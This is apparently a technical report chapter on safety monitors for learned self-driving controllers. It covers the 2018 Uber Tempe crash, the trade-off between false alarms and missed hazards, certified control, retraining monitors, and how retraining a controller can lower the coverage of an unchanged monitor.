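A false alarm wastes time, makes the ride less comfortable, and sometimes causes a rear-end collision. Engineers who expect false alarms may also delay or weaken the braking that a real hazard requires. The clearest documented example of this is a fatal crash in 2018.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, and one employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

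| Time before impact | Speed | What the software detected | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | A vehicle, outside the car's path | Drove on |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | A stationary bicycle, outside the path | Drove on |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | An unknown object, partly in the path | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | A bicycle, fully in the path | Held back emergency braking for one second |
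| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The same, with a collision still ahead | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was already planning a right turn. The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

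Uber called the one-second pause *action suppression*. It applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. During the pause, the software rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over. Uber told the investigators it had added the pause because a false alarm could cause an extreme and unnecessary manoeuvre. The operator got no alert when the pause began. She was looking down at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact.

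Once the pause ended, the software would brake at its limit only if this could prevent the collision altogether. If braking that hard could only make the impact less severe, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

The pause explains only part of the outcome. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. If the car had braked immediately within its own limits, it would still have hit the woman at just over 50 km/h, because the braking would have taken more than a second to reach full strength. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to between 35 and 40 km/h. These are rough estimates, and they ignore the extra time a slower car would have given her to get clear.

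Recognising her earlier would have helped far more. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which keeps an object's history after reclassifying it and allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the new software identified her 88 metres away and braked early enough to prevent the crash.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, a separate system that could have acted as a monitor. It was off whenever Uber's software drove because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. These reasons were unrelated to false alarms. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

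The NTSB accepted that a pause may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected that Uber combined the pause with a design that would not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on an operator whom it rarely checked. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the pause, and the software now braked even when it could only make a crash less severe. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. This is weak evidence that the pause had been unnecessary, because the cars also had better prediction software and drove no faster than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

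### Needless braking on public roads

Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of these, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. This is consistent with the suspicion that automated cars brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it, but the NTSB does not give the causes of these collisions, and some of the cars may have been waiting at a red light.

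In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could cause false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after drivers complained that the emergency braking had activated with nothing ahead. The agency had received 278 complaints, six of which reported a collision with minor injuries. In 2024 it extended the investigation to about 3 million vehicles.

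Robotaxi companies have had similar problems. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, recalled the software in 1,194 vehicles in August 2024 over unexpected hard braking, and NHTSA closed an investigation it had opened in 2022. Amazon's Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 after two motorcyclists ran into the back of test cars that had braked suddenly.

None of these numbers is a false-positive rate. A recall covers every vehicle with the faulty software, including those that never braked needlessly. The first Honda figures amount to one complaint per 6,000 vehicles, but most drivers whose cars brake needlessly probably don't report it, and some complaints may be about justified braking.

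The false-alarm rate of automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car does not apply to a monitor for a learned controller, because emergency braking supervises a human driver. The driver handles most hazards before the system has to act, so designers can set it to brake only when a crash is very close. The driver can also often override a mistaken stop with the accelerator, which a passenger in a robotaxi cannot do. A learned controller also gets into different hazards from a human, such as driving towards an object it has misclassified.

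### What braking rules test

In 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and includes two tests for false activation. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. The system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more of braking in either test. As adopted, the standard gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The industry's main US trade association challenged the standard in court in January 2025. It had earlier warned that avoiding all contact at the required speeds, up to 100 km/h, would make cars brake well before other drivers expect it and cause more rear-end collisions.

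UN Regulation No. 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, requires manufacturers to design emergency braking so that it activates only when a collision is imminent.

The American tests can identify a system that reacts to every metal plate, but they provide little evidence of how often a system brakes needlessly on the road. A system that braked needlessly once in every 1,000 drives like those in the tests would nearly always pass, but would still disrupt many trips.

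### Deriving a threshold from costs

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what they cost compared with the crashes that the monitor prevents. Let *p* be the probability that the car will crash if the monitor does nothing, *H* the harm that braking would avoid in that case, and *F* the harm that needless braking would do. Braking is worthwhile on average when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

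*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that braking would avoid $100,000 of harm if a crash is coming, and that a needless stop costs $500 on average, including the delay, the discomfort and a small chance of a rear-end collision. The monitor should then brake when *p*, the probability of a crash, is above 500 / 100,500, or about 0.5%. Of every 200 alarms at a probability of 0.5%, on average one is for a real hazard and saves $100,000, while the 199 false ones cost $99,500. A monitor can therefore be well designed even though most of its alarms are false.

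The threshold should change with the situation. If a lorry is following closely, a needless stop might cost $20,000 on average, which raises the threshold to about 17%. If the car is already so close to the obstacle that braking would avoid only $10,000 of harm, the threshold is 4.8%. That is higher than 0.5% but still far from certainty, so the formula does not justify Uber's rule against braking merely to soften a crash. *H* has to include the benefit of a less severe crash, because braking too late to prevent a collision may still make a fatal impact survivable.

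The formula requires a real probability, which few monitors provide. A score of 0.5% is useful only if about one in 200 moments with that score would end in a crash. A monitor trained on data with many crashes will overestimate the probability unless its developers correct for how rare hazards are in ordinary driving.

The harms from false alarms and missed hazards are also uncertain, and they fall on different people. Passengers put up with most of the needless stops, while a pedestrian may be injured if the monitor misses a hazard. Some harms build up over time. For example, if people switch off a system after too many false alarms, they also lose its protection against real hazards.

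The formula also compares braking now with not braking at all. A real monitor can decide again a tenth of a second later, when it may have better information, so waiting briefly can be better than either choice.

### Waiting for confirmation

The simplest way to avoid false alarms from brief sensor errors is to act only if the danger persists. Uber's one-second pause worked this way. Stocco and Tonella instead average their monitor's score over the last second, or about 13 camera images, so a single badly rebuilt image rarely raises an alarm.

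Smoothing also delays the response to a real hazard. If the score jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 times the threshold, the one-second average doesn't cross the threshold for about half a second. A car at 50 km/h covers 7 metres in that time.

The monitor can make up for a delay by starting its check earlier, but this creates a different kind of false alarm. In the example of the stopped van, a car at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop on a dry road, including half a second of reaction time. Another second for confirmation raises this to 33 metres. At that distance the controller often still has time to brake or steer around the van by itself, so more of the alarms are unnecessary. Confirmation is therefore most useful for errors that last only a few frames. It does little about persistent false alarms, such as those caused by a bush that looks like a pedestrian from every angle.

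The length of the pause should also depend on speed and distance. A slow car may travel only a few metres during a pause that can use up all the room a fast car has left. Uber's fixed pause had this flaw because it began only when the car already needed hard braking.

### Graded responses

A monitor can respond mildly right away and strengthen its response as the danger becomes clearer. Emergency braking systems in ordinary cars commonly warn the driver before they brake. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the automatic braking 1.4 seconds before.

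A false warning does little harm, but a warning works only if somebody is paying attention, and a robotaxi has no driver to warn. Even when someone is supervising, the NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. A supervisor can therefore be expected to notice failures less reliably as the system gets better at driving. The Tempe operator looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving.

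A driverless car can brake gently while its monitor confirms a hazard. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, confirmation takes one second, and the brakes can then slow the car at 8 m/s² without further delay. If the car holds its speed during that second, it needs 26 metres to stop. If it brakes at 2 m/s² while waiting, it needs about 22 metres, and a driver behind can easily follow the change in speed. Braking hard at once would take only 12 metres, so braking gently first removes less than a third of the distance added by the delay.

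The cost formula shows when a mild response makes sense. In the invented example, suppose gentle braking costs only $20 if needless but avoids only $40,000 of harm if a crash is coming. Gentle braking is then better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds 0.05%, and hard braking is better still once *p* exceeds about 0.8%. A monitor with both options would respond to much weaker signs of danger than one that can only brake hard, but it would need clearer signs before braking hard.

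The drawback is frequent mild interventions. A car that keeps slowing slightly for shadows may never cause a collision, but it annoys its passengers and the drivers behind. The number of false alarms can rise while the total harm they do falls, which is another reason to report how strongly a monitor intervened as well as how often.

### Showing the controller what the monitor will reject

Some false alarms occur because the controller and the monitor estimate the positions of objects slightly differently. Suppose the controller plans to pass a parked van with 50 centimetres to spare. The monitor uses simpler perception software, which places the side of the van 60 centimetres further out than it really is. The planned path overlaps the van's estimated position, so the monitor rejects a safe manoeuvre.

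Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, propose settling such differences before the controller plans its path. They start from a *fail-silent* design, in which a checker blocks the controller's output if it detects a failure, so that a backup system can take over. The monitor's perception software calculates the *free space*, the area it classifies as safe to drive in, and the checker accepts a trajectory only if it lies entirely within this area.

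The proposed change is to send the monitor's free space to the controller as well. The controller then plans only within the area that both channels mark as free. In the example, it would leave a wider gap when passing the van, and the checker would not reject its plan. A faulty monitor cannot make the controller treat an occupied area as free, because taking the overlap can only shrink the free space.

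To check the idea, Mehmed and colleagues wrote an abstract model of the system and compared it with an ideal one that never fails. They used *k-induction*, which proves a property by showing that it holds for the first *k* steps, and that whenever it has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds in the next. Exchanging free space meant their proof no longer had to assume that a working checker accepts every trajectory from a working controller, an assumption they call hardly achievable with two different perception systems.

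In the revised model, the checker never rejects a trajectory while the controller and the monitor both work correctly. If the monitor fails, it can still block a safe trajectory or force the controller to find a different safe one. The proof assumes that only one part of the system fails at a time.

This result is narrower than showing that the car never brakes needlessly. The model contains no roads, distances or sensor errors, and it assumes that two working channels always leave enough shared space for a trajectory. If the monitor reports a nonexistent obstacle across the whole road, the shared space ends there and the car has to stop. This would count as a monitor failure in the model, but passengers would experience it as a false alarm.

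When the shared space is only smaller, a false alarm affects the controller's planning instead of causing the checker to reject a trajectory. The car may slow down or change lanes to avoid an area that only the monitor marks as occupied, which Mehmed and colleagues acknowledge can make the ride less comfortable. A count of rejected trajectories would miss these maneuvers, so a fair comparison would also have to measure how much the exchange changes the driving.

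The design does not address missed hazards, which are left to other measures such as building the two channels differently from each other. If neither channel detects a pedestrian, the area where she is standing remains part of the shared free space.

### Making the controller prove its case

In the design that Chow and colleagues call *certified control*, the controller must give the monitor evidence that its proposed action is safe. It does this with a *certificate*, which contains the action and the sensor readings that support it. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which readings to submit but cannot alter them. The monitor accepts the action only if the evidence passes a fixed set of checks.

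For driving straight ahead, the evidence is a set of LiDAR points, each showing that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points cover the whole lane and that no horizontal gap between them is wide enough to hide an obstacle. In snow, the controller first removes the points that it attributes to snowflakes and builds the certificate from the rest. The monitor needs no snow filter because it only checks whether the remaining points are dense enough.

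Chow and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using paper confetti as snow. The monitor accepted the certificate when the way ahead was clear. They then made the controller's filter too aggressive, and it also removed the points on some plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches. This left gaps in the evidence, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller's side.

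The permitted gap works like a threshold. At one setting, the check rules out obstacles wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres, but only those wider than 90 centimetres at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph. At that distance it can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting would rule out the motorcycle too, but heavy snow would then more often leave too few points for a valid certificate, so the monitor would more often stop the car on an empty road.

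The check also does not distinguish obstacles by material. A paper bag can leave the same gap in the evidence as a rock, so the monitor would brake for both. Thin horizontal objects, such as the arm of a car-park barrier, can lie between two rows of LiDAR points and go undetected.

A second kind of certificate concerns lane markings. The controller submits a camera image and the positions of the lines, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrongly detected lanes, though openpilot corrected all of them by itself within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected certificates when the paint had faded or a queue of cars hid the lines. A passenger whose car braked because of worn paint would call that a false alarm, but Chow and colleagues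 argue that such rejections reflect a real lack of evidence, and that designers who are willing to rely on faint lines can relax the check.

They do not report how often either monitor rejected a safe action. They suggest accumulating evidence over several frames so that a briefly hidden line would not cause a rejection, but this would reintroduce some of the risks of delay.

Certified control is also hard to apply to many learned controllers because it assumes that developers can explain, as a logical argument, why the controller's actions are safe. An end-to-end network doesn't provide such an argument, so developers would have to add separate software to find evidence that each action is safe. The car would have to stop or slow down whenever that software failed to find it.

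### Retraining the monitor on its own false alarms

Developers can also reduce false alarms by training a learned monitor on the scenes it wrongly flagged, as Stocco and Tonella did with their autoencoder. They identified probable false alarms from the car's distance from the centre of the road or from the controller's uncertainty.

One study compared two ways of retraining the monitor's autoencoder. The first adds copies of the wrongly flagged images to the training set and removes some of the familiar ones. The second leaves the set unchanged but gives more weight to images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. The weighted method removed more false alarms on average and caused less *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network gets worse at what it had already learned.

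The table shows results for the version they considered best, which was retrained with the weighted method. All figures are averages over three simulated tracks. Recall is the share of failures in rain that the monitor predicted three seconds ahead.

| | Probable false alarms in sunshine | Recall in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 149 | 73% |
| Retrained, using the controller's uncertainty | 11 | 91% |
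| Retrained, using distance from the centre of the road | 3 | 91% |

Recall was already 100% on one track, so the improvement in recall came entirely from the other two. The results are encouraging because both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. But the sunny test used the same tracks as the retraining, so part of the drop in false alarms may come from the monitor's familiarity with those scenes and may not carry over to a new road.

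The method can also cause the monitor to miss real danger. A controller may cope with an unusual situation several times before it fails. If each success counts as proof of a false alarm, the monitor learns to treat the situation as normal and may raise no alarm when the controller does fail. Stocco and Tonella describe this risk and report that it did not occur in their experiments, where the monitor still detected most failures after retraining.

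The retraining method requires data on how well the controller would have driven without intervention, which developers could not observe on a real vehicle if the monitor braked. They could let the monitor record its alarms without acting on them, but something else, such as an attentive human driver, would then have to keep the car safe. They could also let the monitor act and simulate what would have happened otherwise, but the quality of the retraining would then depend on the simulator.

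## Why a better controller can make the same monitor less effective

Retraining a learned controller can change its monitor's coverage, even when, as here, the monitor takes no part in training and developers connect it afterwards. Developers therefore cannot measure coverage once and rely on the figure for every later controller. Doing so would save a great deal of testing, because they retrain the controller far more often than they change a small, carefully checked monitor.

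### The multiplication argument

Developers who reuse an old coverage figure measure only how often each new controller would crash on its own, and then calculate

vehicle crash rate = (1 − coverage) × controller crash rate

The formula is correct when the crash rate and the coverage are measured on the same controller. It is a mistake to combine a new controller's crash rate with the coverage measured on an old one.

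Engineers can make a similar mistake with safety systems that have two channels, either of which can prevent a failure. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* warns that they cannot simply multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, since they can never be certain that the channels fail independently.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, show that the problem also affects a main program with a checker, and find that checkers are no easier to assess than duplicate programs. Software engineers have argued for years about the value of running several versions of a program side by side, but most accept checkers as obviously good practice. Popov and Strigini suggest that this trust comes from a belief that a checker's errors should have little to do with the main program's, because the checker does a simpler and different job.

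### Coverage as a weighted average

A monitor handles some kinds of hazard better than others. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of each kind among the controller's hazards, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the monitor's coverage for each kind, then

coverage = *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + …

The monitor's design largely determines the *c* values, but the *s* values depend on the controller, and training changes them.

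Suppose a braking monitor prevents 90% of crashes into stopped vehicles but only 30% of crashes with pedestrians who step out from the side. The table compares an old controller with three possible results of retraining it. The hazard and crash counts are invented, and all are for the same distance driven.

| Controller | Stopped-vehicle hazards | Pedestrian hazards | Crashes without monitor | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
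|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 100 | 78% | 22 |
| New, version A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 16 |
| New, version B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 54% | 23 |
| New, version C | 80 | 5 | 85 | 86% | 11.5 |

Version A makes the vehicle safer, but by much less than the multiplication argument predicts. If coverage had stayed at 78%, there would be 8.8 crashes instead of 16. Without the monitor, version B would crash half as often as the old controller, but with it the vehicle crashes slightly more often than before. Coverage can also rise, as it does with version C. That controller is only 15% better, but the vehicle's crashes fall by almost half because the hazards the controller no longer causes are ones the monitor handled badly.

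The vehicle became less safe only with version B, which increased one kind of hazard. If retraining removes some hazards and adds none, the vehicle cannot become less safe, however far the monitor's coverage falls. Popov and Strigini point out that only this kind of improvement is guaranteed in advance to help. Even in ordinary software, fixing a bug that the checker would have caught can introduce one that it misses. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in any situation, so developers have little reason to assume that it only removes hazards.

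Hazards of the same kind can also differ in ways that affect the monitor. A monitor may stop the car in time if the controller approaches a parked van at 30 km/h but not at 50 km/h. If training makes the controller drive faster, coverage can fall even though every crash is still with a parked van. Popov and Strigini divide hazards as finely as possible, treating each individual situation separately. The monitor either catches the error in that situation or doesn't, so coverage is an average of ones and zeros.

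The weights in the average are shares of the controller's hazards, not shares of traffic. Suppose a car does 90% of its driving on open roads, where the monitor's coverage is 90%, and 10% at busy junctions, where it is 50%. Weighting by driving time gives 86%, but if half of the controller's hazards occur at junctions, the true coverage is 70%. The traffic-weighted figure is too high in this example, but it would be too low if more than 90% of the hazards occurred on open roads. Popov and Strigini therefore warn that it can't be used even as a cautious limit.

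In principle, changing the controller could move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. Popov and Strigini consider the extremes unlikely, but they want anyone who reuses a coverage figure to explain how wrong it might be. Sometimes there is a good argument for reusing it. For example, engineers can test how well a computer's checks cope with faults caused by cosmic radiation by exposing the computer to stronger radiation of the same type. Faults become more frequent but their mix should stay the same, so the measured coverage should still apply in normal use. Nothing similar keeps the mix constant when a controller is retrained. Coverage measured by deliberately inserting faults into software is just as uncertain, because the inserted faults may not resemble the real ones.

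### Five versions of one controller

Terrosi and colleagues found no earlier study of the effect and looked for it in the CARLA simulator. They trained an end-to-end controller with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, a reinforcement learning algorithm suited to continuous actions such as steering. They saved five *checkpoints*, or copies of the network at successive stages of training, and called them C1 to C5.

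The monitor stayed the same. It used LiDAR, which the controller did not use, and had no learned components. It compared two consecutive scans to track objects and estimate the relative speed of those ahead. It raised an alarm based on the braking distance.

Each checkpoint drove the same 2,400 scenarios, 600 at each of four difficulty levels. The normal level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles in the town. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The researchers measured coverage by replaying the recorded trips with the monitor on. Each cell of the table gives crashes per kilometre without the monitor, the monitor's coverage, and crashes per kilometre with the monitor.

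| Traffic | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 / 0.76 / 0.228 | 0.50 / 0.76 / 0.120 | 0.66 / 0.69 / 0.205 | 0.54 / 0.72 / 0.151 | 0.29 / 0.57 / 0.125 |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.95 / 0.73 / 0.257 | 0.48 / 0.73 / 0.130 | 0.68 / 0.70 / 0.204 | 0.64 / 0.66 / 0.218 | 0.32 / 0.54 / 0.147 |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.96 / 0.71 / 0.278 | 0.69 / 0.75 / 0.173 | 0.76 / 0.71 / 0.220 | 0.79 / 0.73 / 0.213 | 0.51 / 0.60 / 0.204 |
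| Both doubled | 0.97 / 0.73 / 0.262 | 0.74 / 0.74 / 0.192 | 0.79 / 0.70 / 0.237 | 0.80 / 0.70 / 0.240 | 0.55 / 0.60 / 0.220 |

The results after the first round of training supported the multiplication argument. In normal traffic, the controller's crash rate fell by almost half from C1 to C2, while coverage stayed at 0.76. With twice as many vehicles, coverage rose from 0.71 to 0.75, so the old figure would have slightly underestimated it.

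The argument fails for C5. With twice as many vehicles, the controller's own crash rate fell 26%, from 0.69 per km for C2 to 0.51 for C5. At the coverage of 0.75 measured on C2, the vehicle would have crashed 0.25 × 0.51 = 0.1275 times per km. But coverage had fallen to 0.60, so the vehicle crashed 0.40 × 0.51 = 0.204 times per km, 18% more often than with C2 (0.25 × 0.69 = 0.1725). Coverage would have had to stay above about 0.66 to keep the vehicle as safe as before.

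The vehicle crashed more often with C5 than with C2 at all four levels, though the difference in normal traffic could be due to rounding in the published figures. Averaged over the four levels, C5 on its own would crash 31% less often than C2, but with the monitor, the vehicle crashed 0.174 times per km with C5 and 0.154 with C2. If coverage had not changed, the rate for C5 would have been 0.107, which is 39% below the actual rate.

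With twice as many vehicles, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.52 per km with C2 to 0.31 with C5, while crashes that it couldn't prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20. Hazards that the monitor couldn't resolve had therefore become more frequent with training. Terrosi and colleagues describe this possibility in a diagram, in which training removes hazards that the monitor would have resolved and adds some that it cannot. They did not sort the crashes by type, so nobody knows which hazards these were, or whether the controller had met new kinds of hazard or the old ones at higher speed.

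Coverage does not always fall as a controller improves. C3 drove worse than C2 at every level, and the monitor's coverage was also lower with C3. The vehicle was safer with C5 than with C1 at every level, because the controller's improvement more than made up for the lower coverage.

### False alarms changed in a different way

The table shows the share of safe frames in which the monitor raised an alarm.

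| Traffic | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Pedestrians doubled | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Vehicles doubled | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Both doubled | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Between C1 and C5, the false-positive rate hardly changed at the two levels with the normal number of vehicles but doubled at the two levels with more vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues did not analyse the reasons. A controller that can drive through dense traffic without crashing may spend more time close to other cars, where a braking-distance rule is more likely to raise an alarm.

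From C2 to C5, the false-alarm rate fell slightly at every level while coverage dropped sharply. A developer who tracked only false alarms would have concluded that the monitor suited the new controller better than the old one. False alarms are much easier to observe than missed hazards, so this mistake could happen in practice.

### How far the result can be trusted

Terrosi and colleagues say their experiment proves that the effect can occur but does not show how common it is in real vehicles. Their controllers were very immature. Even C5 would have crashed about once every 3.4 km in normal traffic without the monitor. A controller fit for the road has already learned to avoid most of the hazards that C1 to C5 ran into, and the remaining hazards could be a quite different mix.

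The reported results include no confidence intervals, and the evidence is stronger for the fall in coverage than for the rise in vehicle crashes. The 95% ranges below for the change from C2 to C5 are rough, and assume that trips are independent and that all 600 trips at each level ended in a crash. With twice as many vehicles, coverage fell by 0.10 to 0.20, which is too much to be chance, while the change in the vehicle's crash rate was somewhere between a 4% fall and a 45% rise. Averaged over all four levels, the crash rate rose by 2% to 26%. If some trips reached their destination, the ranges are wider because there were fewer crashes to count.

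All five checkpoints also come from a single training run, and a second run might have produced a different pattern. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) reports that when an adaptive cruise controller was fine-tuned with five random seeds, both reward and measured safety varied from seed to seed and from checkpoint to checkpoint. Terrosi and colleagues' own 2021 slides, from an earlier analysis, show almost the same coverage for the first and last of five controllers.

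The simulated monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them, which makes it look better than it would on the road. The design leaves out another way a better controller could make the vehicle less safe. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely, but that make the monitor brake hard, risking a rear-end collision.

A limited search found no replication with another controller or monitor, and the nearest later results address only parts of the question. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes retraining a camera-based runway controller on situations where it had failed. The retrained version failed much less often, but the old version still did better in one region on a runway outside the training data. Retraining can thus improve a controller overall and still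 add failures, which is the condition for a vehicle to become less safe when its monitor stays the same. The study did not measure whether a monitor would have caught the new failures.

### How often components may fail

Another way to avoid testing the whole vehicle for hundreds of millions of kilometres is to calculate how reliable each part has to be. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from Intel Labs and City, University of London, presents a model for this. The model assumes that an accident requires a failure and a dangerous traffic situation at the same time. If the perception software loses track of the car ahead for a second while that car is far away, nothing happens. Components can therefore be allowed to fail more often than the vehicle is allowed to have accidents.

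The frequency of dangerous situations in the model comes from drone recordings of German motorways, using only traffic moving at 100 to 130 km/h. The model defines a *road hazard* as a moment when the time to collision would be below 5 seconds if the car in front braked gently and the one behind accelerated gently. This definition covers many more situations than those that would end in a crash without a correction. On average, a road hazard lasted about 4 seconds and the next one began about 18 seconds later.

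In the model, the car starts in normal traffic. When a road hazard appears, the perception software either recognises it or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can pass without consequences, lead to an accident, or be recognised late, which can also lead to an accident. A recognised hazard can still lead to an accident if the safety monitor responds badly. The software can also report a hazard that doesn't exist. The researchers gave each transition a probability and calculated the chance of at least one accident in up to 9,100 hours of driving, or about a million kilometres.

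| Assumed failure | Chance of an accident in 9,100 hours |
|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 road hazard in 10,000 | almost 2% |
| Perception overlooks 5 in 10,000 | about 8% |
| Monitor responds badly to 1 recognised hazard in a million, with an accident each time | over 80% |

Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same result as the last figure, which looks surprisingly high. With a new hazard about every 18 seconds, the car meets roughly 1.8 million of them in 9,100 hours, so a failure rate of one in a million leads to 1.8 accidents on average. The researchers' target was at most one severe accident in 100,000 hours. If every bad response caused a severe accident, the monitor could fail only about once in 20 million hazards to meet that target.

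Perception appears to have much more room for error, mainly because the researchers assumed that an overlooked hazard leads to an accident only about once in 10,000 cases. They had no data for this number and varied it to test its effect. If overlooked hazards led to accidents ten times as often as assumed, perception would have to be about ten times as reliable for the same level of safety. Calm traffic adds far less room for error, because the car is in a road hazard nearly a fifth of the time, and a brief failure at a random moment would coincide with a hazard about that often.

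False alarms made hardly any difference in the model, even when the researchers assumed that some caused accidents. This result also depends on the inputs, since the researchers assumed at most one accident per 100,000 false alarms and did not derive that limit from rear-end collision data.

Each probability in the model is specific to a controller, a monitor and a kind of road. Popov and colleagues assumed that the automated car would meet road hazards as often as human drivers do, but a controller that keeps a larger distance would meet fewer. They also acknowledge that the hazards the software overlooks may differ in type from those it recognises at once. Developers would have to estimate the probabilities again after retraining, because keeping the old ones would repeat the mistake of the multiplication argument.

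### What carries over to the next version

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which they call much more onerous than testing each separately. Several researchers have looked for ways to reduce this work or reuse earlier evidence.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate how much crash-free driving by an old version can contribute to confidence in a new one. Their strongest result requires *unconditional improvement*, which means that an assessor assigns a fixed probability to the new version being at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one is. If that probability is 95%, a very long crash-free record with the old version brings the guaranteed confidence in the new one close to 95% before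 the new one has driven. Crash-free trips with the new version can then raise that confidence further.

Without this condition, the old version's good record can eventually reduce confidence in the new version. If assessors know only that newer designs are usually safer than older ones, each additional crash-free trip by the old version makes it more likely that the old version was unusually good and that the new one may not match it.

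Adding an independent monitor to an existing vehicle can satisfy the condition if the monitor's own interventions cause no crashes, because the vehicle then fails only in situations where it would also have failed before. Retraining the controller behind an existing monitor may introduce failures in new situations. C5 drove better than C2 at every difficulty level, but an assessor who concluded from this that the whole vehicle had improved would probably have been wrong.

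If a monitor prevented every crash, its coverage would be 100% whatever mix of hazards the controller produced. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a related case, in which one of two channels is so simple and thoroughly analysed that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect. Such a channel is hard to build for driving. Popov and Strigini distinguish errors in a checker's code from gaps in its specification, and code without errors can still implement a specification with gaps. For example, a monitor that can only brake cannot prevent a side collision that the car could avoid only by speeding up or steering away.

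Developers can also update the monitor. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), which is not about driving, treats a monitor's alarms as depending on both the policy and the learned barrier function, and reports retraining the two together in one test system. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) covers changes to the vehicle rather than the controller. Collisions occurred when the vehicle became heavier or its brakes weaker but the safety filter still used the old values. Correcting the values eliminated the collisions, but with weak brakes the filter then intervened more often.

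That correction was straightforward because the researchers knew which values had changed. Developers who retrain a neural controller don't have a list of such changes, so they first have to find out which hazards the new version causes. Using the monitor's alerts during training would connect the two components even more closely, and Terrosi and colleagues ask whether this would reduce coverage further.

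## How a monitor's interventions enter the controller's training

If a monitor is active while a controller is learning, each intervention changes the experience the controller learns from. Interventions limit crashes during exploration, and they also let the controller train under the conditions in which it will later drive. They change the controller's experience even when the monitor makes no mistakes, so we can assume for now that its verdicts are always correct.

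### One training step with two actions

A car is travelling at 50 km/h, 20 metres behind the stopped van. The controller proposes an acceleration of 0, which would keep the speed constant. At this distance, the barrier filter from the earlier example permits at most −3.4 m/s², so it makes the car brake at that rate. After 100 milliseconds, the car is travelling at 48.8 km/h and is 18.6 metres from the van. If the reward is the distance covered in metres, it is 1.37 for this step.

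After the monitor intervenes, the training program has to store what happened, typically as an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. The action is hard to record because the controller proposed one and the car carried out another. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe four ways to handle this, shown here for the car and the van.

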